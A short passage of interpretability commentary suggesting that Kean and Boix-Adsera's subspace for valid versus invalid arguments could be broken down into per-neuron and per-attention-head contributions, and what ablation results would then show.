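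Kean and Boix-Adsera don't report how much each neuron or attention head contributes to the difference between valid and invalid arguments in the subspace. Researchers could calculate this, because neuron i adds a_i Uᵀv_i to the subspace and attention heads add their own terms. If a few dozen neurons supplied most of the difference, suppressing them should do nearly as much damage as ablating the subspace. If thousands of neurons each supplied a little, no small subset of neurons would be necessary, even though the model's verdict depends on only one or two dimensions.
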